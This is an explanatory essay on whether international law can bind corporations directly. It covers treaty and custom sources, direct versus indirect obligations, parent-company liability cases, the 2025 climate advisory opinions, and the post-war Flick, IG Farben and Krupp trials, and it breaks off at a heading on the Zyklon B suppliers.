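# Binding Corporations Directly Under International Law

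## How international law normally reaches a company

International law is the rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. Most of its duties fall on states. A government that has promised other governments to fight bribery or forced labour passes national laws that bind the companies under its authority. Since 1945, prosecutors, judges, diplomats and campaigners have tried to place duties on companies directly, through criminal trials, civil suits, investment treaties, United Nations standards and a treaty that states are still negotiating. Relying on national laws works least well for transnational corporations, which are groups of companies under common control that operate in more than one state, because each national law normally reaches only part of the group. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are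 a recent example.

### Treaties, custom and soft law

The usual list of the sources of international law is in Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states. The list consists of treaties, custom and general principles of law, with court decisions and scholarly writing as aids to finding the rules. Treaties and custom matter most for companies.

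The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Negotiators settle a text and representatives sign it. Signature can bind a state immediately if the treaty provides for this, but large treaties usually also require ratification, in which the state formally confirms to the others that it consents. In many countries, parliament votes before the state ratifies. Between signing and ratifying, a state must only avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose, and it can end that duty by making clear that it will not join. The treaty must also enter into force, which often requires a set number of ratifications.

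From then on the parties must perform the treaty in good faith, and none of them can use its own national law to excuse a breach. Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state expressly accepts them in writing. A government that dislikes a proposed rule about companies can therefore stay out. If all the states where the largest companies have their headquarters stay out, the treaty does not require any of them to regulate those companies.

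Customary international law is unwritten and harder for states to escape than treaties. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out how to identify it in *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). A customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law, and whoever asserts the rule has to show each element separately. A practice that states don't regard as compulsory is only a usage, while a conviction they don't act on is, in the Commission's phrase, "mere aspiration". Once a rule exists, it binds all states except persistent objectors, which opposed it while it was forming and went on opposing it. A treaty rule can also become custom and bind states that never joined the treaty.

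Companies cannot create a rule of customary international law, even if a thousand of them adopt the same human rights policy. Under the Commission's fourth conclusion, custom forms mainly through the practice of states and sometimes that of international organisations. The conduct of anyone else is at most relevant to assessing what states do.

Soft law consists of standards that states or international organisations formally adopt but that are not legally binding, such as declarations, guidelines and codes of conduct. Its sponsors often hope it will lead to a treaty or become customary law. Until that happens, a company does not break the law by ignoring it.

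### From treaty to company

The 1997 convention against the bribery of foreign officials is typical of how treaties deal with business. It clearly covers bribes that companies pay. The states that join it promise to make bribery a crime, but the convention does not itself make it one, as the American legal scholar Carlos Manuel Vázquez points out in *Direct vs. Indirect Obligations of Corporations Under International Law* (2005).

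Once states have agreed to a treaty, it normally reaches a company through national law, and legal systems differ in how this happens. In the United Kingdom, a treaty has no effect on private parties until Parliament legislates. In the United States, the constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, and courts can apply some of them without a further statute. Vázquez argues that even in the United States the company's duty comes from national law, because the constitution gives the treaty its force inside the country.

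In the last step, a regulator, prosecutor or court applies the national law to the company. Civil liability means the company must compensate the people it has harmed, who normally bring the claim themselves. Criminal liability means a prosecutor proves an offence and a court imposes a punishment. Regulatory, or administrative, liability means a public authority enforces an industry's rules with orders, fines or the loss of a licence. Treaties often let each state choose which kinds of liability to use. ESCR-Net, an international network of human rights groups, gives the example of a UN protocol on the sale of children, under which a company's liability may be "criminal, civil or administrative".

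A private company may mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) advised on what the sponsoring state owes, and gave an unusually explicit account of how international law reaches companies through states. It explained that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea binds only the states that have joined it. The convention's rules take effect for mining contractors because each sponsoring state must use its power over them to make them comply. The International Seabed Authority also applies regulations to contractors.

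The chamber also read a sponsoring state's "responsibility to ensure" that its contractor complies as a duty to make the best possible effort, without guaranteeing the result. If the state has adopted suitable laws and taken suitable measures to secure compliance, it is not liable for damage the contractor causes by breaking the rules anyway. Most indirect regulation leaves a similar gap, in which a company can cause harm even though the state has met its obligations.

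### Where the chain breaks

The host state, where a company operates, is the obvious one to regulate a mine or factory on its soil, but Vázquez collects the usual reasons why it may not. Some governments are corrupt and pass lax rules or enforce good ones poorly. Others want to protect their people but are poor, have less economic power than the companies, and relax their rules to attract investment. Commentators fear that such states will undercut one another in a race to the bottom. A host government may also be complicit, by sharing in the profits or sending its own police to clear the land.

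The home state, where a company is incorporated or has its headquarters, usually has stronger courts and effective authority over the people who run the group, but it often lacks a motive to regulate what the company does abroad. Vázquez doubts that home states are eager to burden their own companies for the benefit of people elsewhere unless international law requires it. He suspects that when they do act, they are more likely to be protecting a constituency at home, such as workers who fear losing their jobs to cheaper labour abroad. Some home states now require companies to carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for their harm to people, but they adopted those laws long after the problem was familiar.

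Company law adds another difficulty because it treats a transnational corporation, which looks like one business, as a collection of separate legal persons. Each subsidiary, a company that another company controls, has its own property and debts. The parent company that controls it is ordinarily just a shareholder, so it stands to lose only what it invested. If a subsidiary causes a disaster, the subsidiary owes the damages, and it may own little apart from the site of the disaster. In a 2019 passage quoted in UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, the UK Supreme Court said that the starting point is that owning shares gives a parent the opportunity to take control of a subsidiary's affairs but no duty to do so.

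That judgment, *Vedanta v Lungowe*, nonetheless opened a way round the shield. In the case, 1,826 Zambians living near the Nchanga copper mine alleged that toxic discharges since 2005 had damaged their health and their farming. According to Cambridge University Press' *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care* (2019), the court held unanimously that a parent can owe a duty of care to people whom its foreign subsidiary harms, and that English courts could hear the case. One reason for hearing it in England was that Zambia had too few lawyers experienced enough to run such a claim. The ruling settled only where the case could go ahead, and left for trial whether Vedanta had owed or broken a duty.

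In 2025 an English court did hold a parent liable. The Fundão dam in Brazil had collapsed ten years earlier, killing 19 people and polluting the length of the Doce River (Tobin and Denina, *BHP Liable For 2015 Brazil Dam Collapse*). The mining company Vale and a Brazilian subsidiary of the mining group BHP each owned half of Samarco, the Brazilian company that operated the dam. The judgment, published by vLex, traces the ownership from that subsidiary up to BHP's Australian parent, which then ran the group jointly with a British parent. The High Court found both parents liable. The law firm Linklaters explains that Brazilian law makes a "polluter" pay for environmental damage regardless of fault, and that the court counted BHP as a polluter because it and Vale controlled Samarco. The court also found negligence. Sidley's *English High Court Finds BHP Liable* (2025) describes the case as the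 first to find a UK-domiciled parent liable for the actions of an overseas subsidiary.

The shield is therefore not absolute, but getting past it was slow. In autumn 2026 the two sides were still preparing for the trial that will set the compensation, and Law360's *Pogust-BGI Dispute Threatens £36B Dam Trial Prep, BHP Says* describes how a quarrel between the claimants' law firms was disrupting those preparations. Getting past the shield also depended on Brazil having a strict statute. In both cases the duty came from national law (English negligence law in one, Brazilian law in the other), and neither court had to find that a company had broken international law.

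### Direct and indirect obligations

Everything so far belongs to the indirect model. An *indirect obligation* is a duty that international law places on a state to regulate companies, so that the company is bound only by national law. A *direct obligation* is a duty that international law places on the company itself, whether or not a state has enacted it in national law. Scholars dispute how many direct obligations companies have today, and some doubt that they have any.

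A treaty's wording is a poor guide to whether an obligation is direct or indirect. The 1929 Warsaw Convention on air transport says a "carrier shall be liable" for injury to a passenger in certain circumstances. Vázquez classes this as indirect, although it reads like a duty on the airline. On his analysis, the convention obliges states to apply that rule of liability when such disputes come before their courts, and only a state can breach it. A useful test is to imagine that the state has done all it promised but the company has still done what is forbidden. The obligation is direct if the company has then broken international law, and indirect if nobody has.

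Vázquez notes that under an indirect obligation, directors legally need to consider only the national laws of the places where their company operates. A direct obligation also exposes the company to enforcement by an international body, including one that states set up later.

Even when a duty is direct, using it requires knowing who it binds, who can invoke it, and which body enforces it. A rule can answer one of these questions well and leave the others unanswered, as a hypothetical case shows.

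### A poisoned river

Suppose a mining company keeps its waste behind an earth wall above a river. To save money, it lets some of the waste run off at night. Arsenic gets into the water, and the people of three villages downstream fall ill and lose their fish and crops. The mining company's parent, in another state, owns all its shares and has refused to pay for a stronger wall. The host government collects royalties from the mine.

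Written as a duty on the state, the rule might run:

> Each State Party shall prohibit mining companies in its territory from discharging toxic waste into rivers, and shall ensure that the victims of such discharges can obtain compensation.

If the host state has ratified the treaty, passed a statute to implement it and kept its courts working, the villagers can sue the subsidiary, the regulator can close the mine, and a prosecutor may be able to bring charges. The treaty takes effect through the statute, so no one needs to cite the treaty in court.

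If the host state ratified the treaty and then did nothing, it has broken the treaty, but the treaty gives the villagers no claim against the subsidiary. Other parties to the treaty could protest, though they have little reason to start a dispute over a river in another country. If the host state has accepted a human rights court that hears individuals, the villagers might complain there, but the defendant would be the state. The European Court of Human Rights works this way. The Inter-American Court took the same approach in its 1988 *Velásquez-Rodríguez* judgment, which held a state responsible for failing to prevent or punish abuses without finding that private individuals had violated the regional convention. The villagers might win money from their government, but the mining company would pay nothing unless the government then pursued it.

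They are worse off if the host state never ratified the treaty, because it then has no duty under the treaty to breach. They are also worse off if the state legislated and inspected diligently but the subsidiary fooled the inspectors. In that case, on the seabed chamber's reading of "ensure", nobody has broken international law. The home state has not breached the rule either, since it covers only mines in a state's own territory. Their remaining option is to sue the parent in its home courts, under whatever national law those courts apply, as the Zambian and Brazilian claimants did.

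Written as a duty on the company, the rule might run:

> No mining company shall discharge toxic waste into a river. A company that does so shall compensate the victims. These duties apply whether or not national law provides for them.

States would still have to conclude this treaty and bring it into force. Once they had, it would bind the company instead of the state. The subsidiary would therefore be in breach from the first night, even if the host state had never legislated or a ministry had issued a permit for the discharge.

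A treaty that binds a company directly does not by itself give villagers a way to collect money the company owes them. Article 34 of the *1945 Statute of the International Court of Justice* (Centre for International Law text) allows only states to be parties to cases, so neither the villagers nor the company can be a party there. Human rights courts like the one in Strasbourg hear complaints against states, not companies. A national judge might apply the treaty's rule, but only where national law allows judges to apply treaties directly, so the villagers would still depend on a state. For them to be paid, the treaty would also have to let them file a claim, name a court to hear it, and oblige states to seize the company's assets if it refused to pay.

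Without those clauses, the direct duty gives them one real but distant advantage. If states created a tribunal years later, it could judge the poisoning without applying law retroactively, because the duty already bound the company when it opened the valve. Vázquez points to the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, which could punish individuals for crimes committed before the tribunals existed.

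The rule as drafted still doesn't cover the parent. It binds only the company that discharges, and the parent discharged nothing, though it refused the money for the wall. The villagers could win outright and still be left as creditors of a bankrupt mine, while the group's wealth is held in the home state. Whoever drafts a direct duty has to decide how much control over a company makes the controller answerable for what the company does, much as the English judge had to decide about BHP.

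## Whether companies can owe duties under international law

The rule binding the mining company directly assumes that international law can bind companies. Most arguments on this question go back to an opinion about the United Nations. After assassins killed the UN's mediator in Palestine, Count Folke Bernadotte, in 1948, the General Assembly asked whether the UN could itself claim compensation from a state responsible for harm to one of its agents. The International Court of Justice concluded in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) that it could.

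### The 1949 opinion

The UN Charter did not settle the question, so the Court asked whether the UN had international legal personality, the capacity to hold rights or duties under international law. Its main premise was that the subjects of a legal system, those who hold rights and duties in it, need not be identical in nature or in the extent of their rights. Their nature depends on the needs of the community.

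The judges then noted that states had given the UN its own organs and tasks, and had promised to assist it and carry out its Security Council's decisions. States had also made a convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, which created rights and duties between the UN and each state that signed. The Court could not see how such a convention could work unless both sides had international personality. It concluded that the UN was an international person, though not a state. A state has all the rights and duties that international law recognises, while an organisation has only those that follow from its purposes and functions, as specified or implied in its founding documents and developed in practice.

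Lawyers apply this reasoning to companies by analogy. The opinion is good authority that an entity can owe duties without resembling a state, but it is poor evidence that companies already owe them, because the Court inferred the UN's legal personality from functions that states had entrusted to it. A company's founders set its purposes under a state's company law, and states have given few companies any task under international law.

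The American law professor Alvarez (2011), in *Are Corporations “Subjects” of International Law?*, points out that the Court's reasoning is circular, because it inferred that the UN was a legal person from the fact that the UN acted like one. This does little harm if "person" is just a label for rights and duties that states have already conferred, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the label to derive new ones.

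### Whether states could bind companies

Writers in this debate often merge three claims: that states could place duties on companies under international law, that existing international law already does so, and that states should. A scholar can accept the first and reject the other two, as Vázquez largely does.

He sees no conceptual obstacle to states agreeing to bind private parties directly. He follows Steven Ratner, whose 2001 article in the *Yale Law Journal* makes one of the fullest cases for corporate duties. Ratner reasons that states have already accepted some rights and duties for companies, so nothing in theory prevents them from accepting more. Kamminga (2004), in *Corporate Obligations under International Law*, also found no objection in principle.

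The European Union shows that states can use a treaty to bind companies directly, because its member states adopted competition rules by treaty that apply to businesses themselves. The European Commission can fine a business that breaks these rules, and injured competitors can rely on them in national courts. The arrangement therefore establishes who is bound, who can invoke the duty, and which body enforces it. Vázquez notes that some observers no longer regard the EU as an international regime, because its law overrides national law and applies directly to individuals, as federal law does. Even so, the member states created this system by treaty. The example does not show whether states would surrender as much control to a looser, worldwide body.

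On an older view, which Alvarez finds still dominant among European scholars, only states and the organisations they create are subjects of international law. James Crawford and Christopher Greenwood, who both later became judges of the International Court of Justice, took this view as expert witnesses in an American lawsuit. But Greenwood's statement that human rights law "still imposes obligations only upon States" is about the law as it stood, and states can change the law. Rosalyn Higgins, another future judge of the Court, wanted to drop the division into "subjects" and "objects". She called it an intellectual prison that lawyers had built for themselves, and preferred to call companies, individuals and states "participants".

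### Whether existing law already does

In a summary of his article *Horizontal Human Rights Law* (2007), the legal scholar John Knox describes the human rights duties of private parties as a pyramid. At the wide base, international law only requires governments to protect people from one another and lets governments decide what private parties must do. At the next level, it specifies the private duty but still leaves enforcement to governments. Above that, it places a few duties directly on private parties, such as the duty not to commit genocide. At the top are the limited circumstances in which an international body, such as the International Criminal Court, enforces those duties. Claims that companies already have direct duties often rest on examples from the two lower levels.

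The most quoted example comes from a non-binding text, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, whose preamble addresses "every individual and every organ of society". The American scholar Louis Henkin argued that these words exclude no company and no market, and that the Declaration "applies to them all". Vázquez accepts that companies are among the organs of society, but notes that the preamble's role for them is to promote respect for rights through teaching and education and to support further "progressive measures, national and international". A company could do all of that and still have no legal duty until those measures were adopted. The Declaration was not a treaty, and although many of its rights have probably become customary law, even supporters of corporate duties concede that this part of the preamble has not. Alvarez raises much the same doubts about Henkin's reading.

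The law of the sea is a better example. Article 137 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provides that no state "or natural or juridical person", which includes companies, may appropriate any part of the international seabed. As with the Warsaw Convention, that wording does not prove that the duty is direct, and the seabed chamber's 2011 opinion is evidence against it. A company that wants to mine, however, signs a contract with the International Seabed Authority. The convention makes it liable for damage from its wrongful acts, and the seabed chamber can hear disputes over the contract. Here too each of the three questions has an answer, but the company has agreed to be bound in return for a licence. This model is promising wherever companies need something that only an international body can give them, but it does not show that international law binds companies that have made no such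 agreement.

According to Vázquez, the few rules of international law that bind private parties directly are mainly those on war crimes, crimes against humanity and forced labour. Many lawyers would add genocide, but the ban on torture is generally thought to bind only those acting for a state. International tribunals have convicted individuals of such crimes, so the duties of individuals are not in doubt. Scholars disagree about whether a company also breaks international law when its managers do.

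American judges often reasoned that international prohibitions bind companies because the prohibitions do not distinguish them from human beings. If one person may not do something, they argued, neither may a group. One expert told a court that it would be odd if the law protected a company that traded in slaves or supplied poison gas for genocide. Alvarez objects that nearly all the precedents those judges cited had bound states or punished individuals. The law's silence about companies is also a weak basis for custom, because only human beings have traditionally been prosecuted, which leaves little practice, or acceptance as law, that covers companies.

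Vázquez takes a middle position by separating rules of conduct from rules about who answers for a breach. On his reading, even Crawford and Greenwood may accept that the ban on slavery applies to what people do on a company's behalf, and deny only that the company itself is liable. He doesn't think holding the company liable is a large further step. Companies, like states, are artificial persons made up of human beings. The law lets shareholders limit their liability, and in exchange the company answers for what its agents do. Exempting the company from rules that bind every human being would undo that bargain.

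A few rulings suggest that judges will accept that international law binds companies directly. At Nuremberg, an American tribunal wrote of offences "committed by Farben", a chemical company, though only its managers were on trial. In the *Nevsun* case of 2020, Canada's Supreme Court refused to rule out a company's liability under customary law. Van Sliedregt (2025), in *The Future of International Criminal Justice is Corporate*, adds that in 2014 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon read "person" to include companies when it dealt with contempt of court. She favours corporate liability but calls it rare at the international level. A lawyer can therefore credibly argue that a company that uses slaves itself breaks international law, but the point is not settled.

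### The climate opinions of 2025

In July 2025 two international courts published advisory opinions on climate change, and both dealt with private companies. The International Court of Justice advised the UN General Assembly on the duties of states. It said that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, which includes regulating the private emitters under their jurisdiction. A state that doesn't can be responsible for its own failure to regulate. On the Court's account, an oil company that complied with weak national rules would not have breached any legal duty.

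The Inter-American Court of Human Rights was more specific about business in its Advisory Opinion OC-32/25. It told states to make companies carry out due diligence on human rights and the climate and disclose their emissions, which gives companies only indirect obligations. The Court also recognised a peremptory norm, a rule that states may not set aside by agreement, against conduct that could irreversibly damage the balance of the ecosystems on which life depends. Peremptory status concerns how firmly a rule binds, so it does not extend the norm to companies, though campaigners may argue that it does. The Court can also hold only states responsible.

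Neither opinion is binding in the way a judgment is. The International Court of Justice interpreted treaties and customary rules that already bind states, and governments and judges give its interpretation great weight. The Inter-American Court's opinion concerns the members of the Organization of American States, and the Court expects judges in countries that have joined the American Convention on Human Rights to take account of its interpretations. If a Colombian judge does so, a company in Colombia might be affected, but its duty would come from Colombian law.

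Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make a similar argument about AI. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty about a grave and irreversible harm is no reason to delay preventing it. They conclude that states must regulate AI development to reduce the risk of human extinction. Even if this argument is right, the duty falls on governments, and an AI developer would have only the duties its government enacted.

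### Duties that only national law enforces

Vázquez argues that if a treaty says companies "shall" do something but only national courts apply it, the duty is usually national law with an international origin. He tests this argument against *Drittwirkung*, or third-party effect, the European doctrine that the European Convention on Human Rights also matters between private parties. Even a defender he quotes concedes that the private wrongdoer's legal position is unchanged under the convention, and that the fault lies with the state whose laws, courts or officials failed to protect the victim.

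Vázquez treats enforcement by an international body as proof that a duty is direct, but he does not treat the lack of such enforcement as proof that it is indirect. Without it, he requires other evidence that states meant to bind the company. States could say so expressly, or provide for international bodies to enforce the duty against companies later. Critics sometimes read him as holding that no duty is direct unless an international body enforces it. López Latorre (2020), in *In Defence of Direct Obligations for Businesses Under International Human Rights Law*, reads him this way and objects that having an obligation is different from enforcing it. The objection is sound, since states themselves owe many duties that no court can enforce, but Vázquez had already accepted this point.

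López Latorre then argues that companies have partial legal personality and direct obligations under existing law, but concludes that these obligations are limited and depend wholly on states to implement and enforce them. The people downstream of the mine would notice little difference between his position and Vázquez's, because under either one a state must act before anyone pays them. The dispute matters more to a national judge, who may be more willing to apply an international standard to a company already bound by it, and to a future tribunal judging past conduct.

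### Whether companies with rights should have duties

The British lawyer Andrew Clapham makes the best-known argument from fairness in a 2006 book on the human rights obligations of non-state actors. The company that published *The Sunday Times* could complain under the European Convention on Human Rights that Britain had violated its freedom of expression. If a newspaper has enough legal personality to have rights under the Convention, Clapham argues, it surely has enough to have duties under human rights law. He would put the burden of proof on those who say that only states have such duties. Investment treaties strengthen the argument because many let foreign companies bring claims against governments. Carrillo-Santarelli (2015), in *Regulating companies’ human rights obligations is controversial but necessary, says academic*, similarly argues that companies benefit from international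 economic law and should, for consistency, be held accountable.

This argument that companies can owe duties is hard to rebut, but it doesn't establish that any particular duty exists. States can grant a right without attaching a duty to it, and they often have in investment treaties. The argument's force is mainly political, because governments that gave companies enforceable rights cannot plausibly claim that international law is unable to deal with companies.

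Alvarez warns that if companies are persons because they have some rights, lawyers will also argue that, as persons, they should have more. He points to the US Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, which treated companies as associations of people and struck down limits on their political spending. He also observes that human rights advocates insist companies are international persons when the advocates want to sue them, but resist the idea when companies sue governments.

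David Bilchitz, a South African legal scholar, argues that human rights protect the dignity of the individual, which a company can injure as badly as a government can. On his view, a state's duty to protect people from companies makes sense only if companies already have a duty not to harm them. Vázquez answers arguments of this type by pointing out that the American founders also believed in natural rights, but their Bill of Rights restrains government and mostly leaves private conduct to ordinary law. People can agree that a right is universal and still disagree about whom the law should bind to protect it.

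Individuals have also gained a standing in international law that companies have not. In *Beyond Human Rights* (2016), the German scholar Anne Peters argues that individuals are now subjects of international law in their own right. That argument does not easily extend to companies, which exist only because a state's law created them. Alvarez contrasts companies with stateless people, who have rights under international law even though no country recognises them as its nationals.

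### Letting states off, and letting companies in

A common fear is that governments will use companies' duties as an excuse to neglect their own. Kenneth Anderson, an American law professor, argued before a US court in litigation over the herbicide Agent Orange that duties on companies divide responsibility, dilute accountability and morally excuse states. Vázquez doubts this, because states make international law and should welcome duties on companies if these reduced their own burden, yet most have been hesitant. Kamminga adds that the company's obligations can supplement the state's without replacing them. Criminal law already works this way, since a state that organises a genocide is responsible alongside the officials who carry it out. The fear is a better reason to state in any treaty that the state's duties continue than to have no treaty.

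Knox worries that repressive governments can use private duties as an excuse to limit rights, since governments have repeatedly proposed lists of duties that people owe to the state or to society. In *Horizontal Human Rights Law* he therefore sets two conditions. First, any new private duty must match someone else's human right, as a duty not to enslave does, and must give the state no new claim on its citizens. Second, supporters of a direct duty must show that an indirect one would not be enough. Knox does not oppose regulating private conduct, and in a later exchange, *John H. Knox responds to Jacob Katz Cogan* (2011), he agreed that human rights law was moving strongly towards more of it. His second condition is demanding but fair. For the poisoned river, supporters could meet it by showing that host states do not regulate companies and that home states will not.

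States make international law largely by consenting to it, and a company that becomes a "subject" of that law may want a say in making it too. Companies already sit on government delegations and help to set technical standards, and employers' representatives vote in the International Labour Organization. Alvarez worries that if arbitrators came to see foreign investors as equal stakeholders in an investment treaty, they might stop states from amending or ending it without the investors' agreement, though he admits that nobody can predict this with confidence. He proposes asking what states want companies to do under each set of rules, rather than whether companies are subjects. That seems right, and supporters of corporate duties would lose very little by it, because a treaty can forbid a company to use forced labour without giving it any general status as a subject.

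### Duties written for states

Even a willing treaty conference would have to decide which duties companies can sensibly bear. Companies can take on the duty not to enslave anyone without any change, but not governmental functions such as providing fair trials, which Ratner leaves out. Economic and social rights are harder. Under the main covenant on those rights, a state must work towards decent wages, health care and housing "to the maximum of its available resources". Vázquez asks whether a company with the same duty would have to pay the highest wages it could afford, or provide health care for the whole surrounding town. Someone would have to decide how much profit the company could keep, and he thinks that bodies representing all of society should make such choices.

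Ratner would vary a company's duties according to how closely it works with the government, how closely it is tied to the people affected, which right is at stake, and where in the company the people responsible sit. A mining company that runs a closed town with its own guards would owe the town's residents far more than a distant supplier would. The scheme is sensible, but it gives a manager much less certainty than a statute does. Bilchitz would go further and have companies help fulfil people's rights as well as avoid harm, which again raises Vázquez's question of how much is enough.

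### Why states hold back

Vázquez's deepest objection is that direct duties, if effectively enforced, would take away a state's control over whether its companies comply with international law. While only states answer for breaches, a government can decide that its companies will ignore a rule, shield them from punishment and take the blame itself. He thinks this choice has some value, because international law sometimes changes when states break an old rule and others come to accept the new practice. He compares the shift to direct duties to the founding of the United States, when a central government that could only give orders to the member states gained the power to legislate for individuals.

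Vázquez expects that direct duties without enforcement would achieve little. States often obey unenforced rules because they worry about retaliation, their reputation and the survival of a system they benefit from. A company under pressure from competitors has fewer such reasons, and would tend to comply only when it stood to lose more by breaking the rule than by keeping it. Vázquez calls his account sketchy and says the subject needs more research. The account probably understates how much large companies care about their investors, insurers and customers. But those pressures work best on companies with a public reputation to protect, which the subsidiary above the river may not have.

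In his view, states might accept direct duties for companies on a few specific matters, such as torture, where they are convinced that no one should ever condone a violation. For other matters, he suggests indirect duties, perhaps beginning with an agreement among developing countries on common standards for multinationals operating in their territory, to prevent a race to the bottom.

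## The trials of German industrialists after the Second World War

Between 1946 and 1948, American, British and French courts in occupied Germany tried owners and managers whose companies had used slave labour, taken over factories in conquered countries or supplied poison gas to concentration camps. Prosecutors did not charge any company, but the American judges in one of these courts wrote of offences "committed by Farben". Lawyers still disagree about whether the judgments show that international law bound the companies as well as the men who ran them.

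### The Charter and Law No. 10

In August 1945 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union agreed on a Charter for the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg. The tribunal was to try the major war criminals for crimes against peace (planning or waging an aggressive war), war crimes and crimes against humanity.

Article 9 of the Charter also allowed the tribunal to declare an organisation criminal while trying one of its members. The declaration made later trials of members easier, because Article 10 required the courts in those trials to treat the organisation's criminal character as proved, but it did not punish the organisation itself. Prosecutors named six groups, including the SS and, as the International Military Tribunal's *Trial of the Major War Criminals* records, the General Staff and High Command. The tribunal declared three of them criminal. All six belonged to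 the state or the Nazi Party. The word "organisation" was broad enough to cover a company, but nobody asked the tribunal to declare a company criminal.

The prosecutors indicted one leading arms manufacturer, Gustav Krupp, who had headed the Krupp steel and weapons concern until 1943. He was too ill, physically and mentally, to stand trial. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Nuremberg Trial Defendants* notes that the tribunal separated his case from the others before the hearings opened, and that prosecutors never presented the brief they had prepared against him. The Americans had earlier proposed indicting his son Alfried, who by then owned the concern, but the other three prosecuting teams wanted fewer defendants. When Gustav proved unfit for trial, the tribunal refused to add Alfried as a defendant. Gustav never recovered enough for a later trial and died in 1950.

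In December 1945 the Control Council, the four powers' joint government of Germany, enacted *Law No. 10*, which gave the occupiers a uniform legal basis for prosecuting the less prominent war criminals whom the international tribunal did not try. The law covered accessories and people who took "a consenting part" in a crime as well as those who committed it, and its penalties ranged from forfeiture of property to death. The Americans set up tribunals with American judges in their own zone. Three of these tribunals' twelve trials dealt with industry.

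### Flick

Friedrich Flick controlled one of Germany's largest coal and steel groups. He and five associates went on trial in April 1947, charged with using slave labour, plundering property in occupied France and the Soviet Union, forcing Jewish owners to give up their businesses, and belonging to or supporting the SS. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal dismissed the count about Jewish businesses. Its judges read crimes against humanity as offences against people's lives and liberty, which excluded the compulsory taking of industrial property.

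In December 1947 the tribunal convicted Flick of using slave labour, of plunder and of financing the SS, and sentenced him to seven years. Otto Steinbrinck received five years for his part in the SS, and Bernhard Weiss two and a half for slave labour. The tribunal acquitted the other three defendants.

The main defence to the slave labour charge was necessity, the claim that a person had no real choice but to commit the crime because refusing would have brought grave harm. US Military Tribunal Nuremberg's *The IG Farben Trial* (1948), the judgment in the next industrial case, quotes the Flick court's reasoning at length. The government set production quotas, allocated the workers and punished firms that fell short, and the secret police stood ready to act against anyone who obstructed it. The court therefore accepted the defence for four of the six men, but rejected it for Weiss and Flick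 because Weiss, with Flick's approval and under no compulsion, had sought to build more freight cars than the quota required and had obtained Russian prisoners of war to do the work.

### IG Farben

IG Farben, formed by a merger of chemical companies in 1925, employed 187,700 people by 1942 and held stakes in about 900 firms in Germany and abroad. Prosecutors indicted 24 of its leaders. One was too ill to stand trial, and the case against the other 23 lasted 152 days. The charges were aggressive war, conspiracy to wage it, plunder, slave labour and, for three of the men, membership of the SS.

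The judges acquitted all the defendants of the charges of aggressive war and conspiracy. They found that Farben's leaders had helped to rearm Germany, but did not find that the leaders had known of Hitler's plans to attack. The judges also refused to treat support for a war already under way as a crime. They thought if they convicted people below those who had led the country into war, they would have no sensible place to draw the line, and liability could reach even the farmer who grew more food or the housewife who saved fat for munitions.

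The prosecution had more success with the plunder charges. After France's defeat in 1940, Farben used its influence with the occupation authorities to keep licences and raw materials from the French dye manufacturers. Once they were desperate enough to negotiate, it demanded control of their industry. The French offered a joint sales company in which Farben would hold a minority, but in 1941 they had to accept a new company, Francolor, of which Farben owned 51 percent. The judges held that a sale made under such pressure was plunder even if the buyer paid a fair price. They found no plunder in Farben's dealings with Rhône-Poulenc, a drug manufacturer whose plants were in the unoccupied part of France, because Farben could not threaten it with seizure by the army.

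The slave labour charge centred on a synthetic rubber and fuel plant that Farben built near the Auschwitz concentration camp. The judges found that the government had favoured the project but had not forced Farben to choose the site, and that the supply of prisoners had been an important reason for choosing it. Farben later paid for a separate camp, Monowitz, to house the prisoners beside the plant. When prisoners became too weak to work, the SS sent many of them to the gas chambers at Birkenau.

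The judges concluded from the Flick case and a French judgment against the steel magnate Hermann Röchling that a government order excuses a person only if it leaves him no moral choice. The excuse fails if he helped to bring the order about, went beyond it or acted on his own initiative. On that basis they convicted the three men most directly responsible for the Auschwitz plant, the superior of one of them, and Carl Krauch, who had helped to allocate forced workers to the chemical industry. They acquitted managers of other plants who had known that their workforce included slave labourers, because the evidence did not show that those managers had sought slave labour.

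The tribunal convicted thirteen men and acquitted ten. It found nine guilty of plunder and five guilty of slave labour. Fritz ter Meer was the only one convicted of both. The sentences ran from eighteen months to eight years, and two of the men went free at once because they had already been in custody for longer than their sentences.

Judge Paul Hebert would have convicted all but three of the defendants of using slave labour. He thought Farben had taken the workers because it wanted to keep up production, so its leaders' will had "coincided with the governmental solution". In his full dissent, reproduced by the Mazal Library, he added that Farben had cooperated with the regime without reserve and expected rewards in return. Hebert's view is more convincing than the majority's, because a threat, however strong, does not explain a manager's conduct if he had no wish to resist.

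### Krupp

The tribunal that tried Alfried Krupp came close to Hebert's position. Harvard Law School's *NMT Case 10* lists twelve defendants and evidence from more than 200 witnesses. The charges were again aggressive war, conspiracy, plunder and slave labour. The judges dismissed the aggressive war and conspiracy charges once the prosecution had presented its case. According to *United States v Krupp* (1948), they convicted all but one of the defendants on the slave labour charge. They also convicted six, including Krupp, of plunder.

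The Nuernberg Military Tribunal in the Krupp case examined how the Flick court had handled necessity and took a stricter line. It asked what each man would have suffered by refusing. Krupp might have lost control of his factories and the others their jobs, but the judges did not think this could justify working concentration camp prisoners in the conditions the tribunal had found. They also held that a threat is no excuse when the accused wanted the same thing as the person making it. They gave judgment on 31 July 1948, one day after the Farben tribunal passed its sentences. Two American courts applying the same law in the same city had reached quite different results on similar facts, which makes it hard to extract a single rule on necessity from the trials.

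Krupp's sentence was also heavier than any in the other two cases. The European Command's *Order of Military Governor Confirming and Revising the Sentence Imposed* (1949) describes it as twelve years in prison and the forfeiture of all his property. Because he personally owned the company, his sentence came closer than any other to penalizing a company, though in law it punished only him.

### The suppliers of Zyklon B

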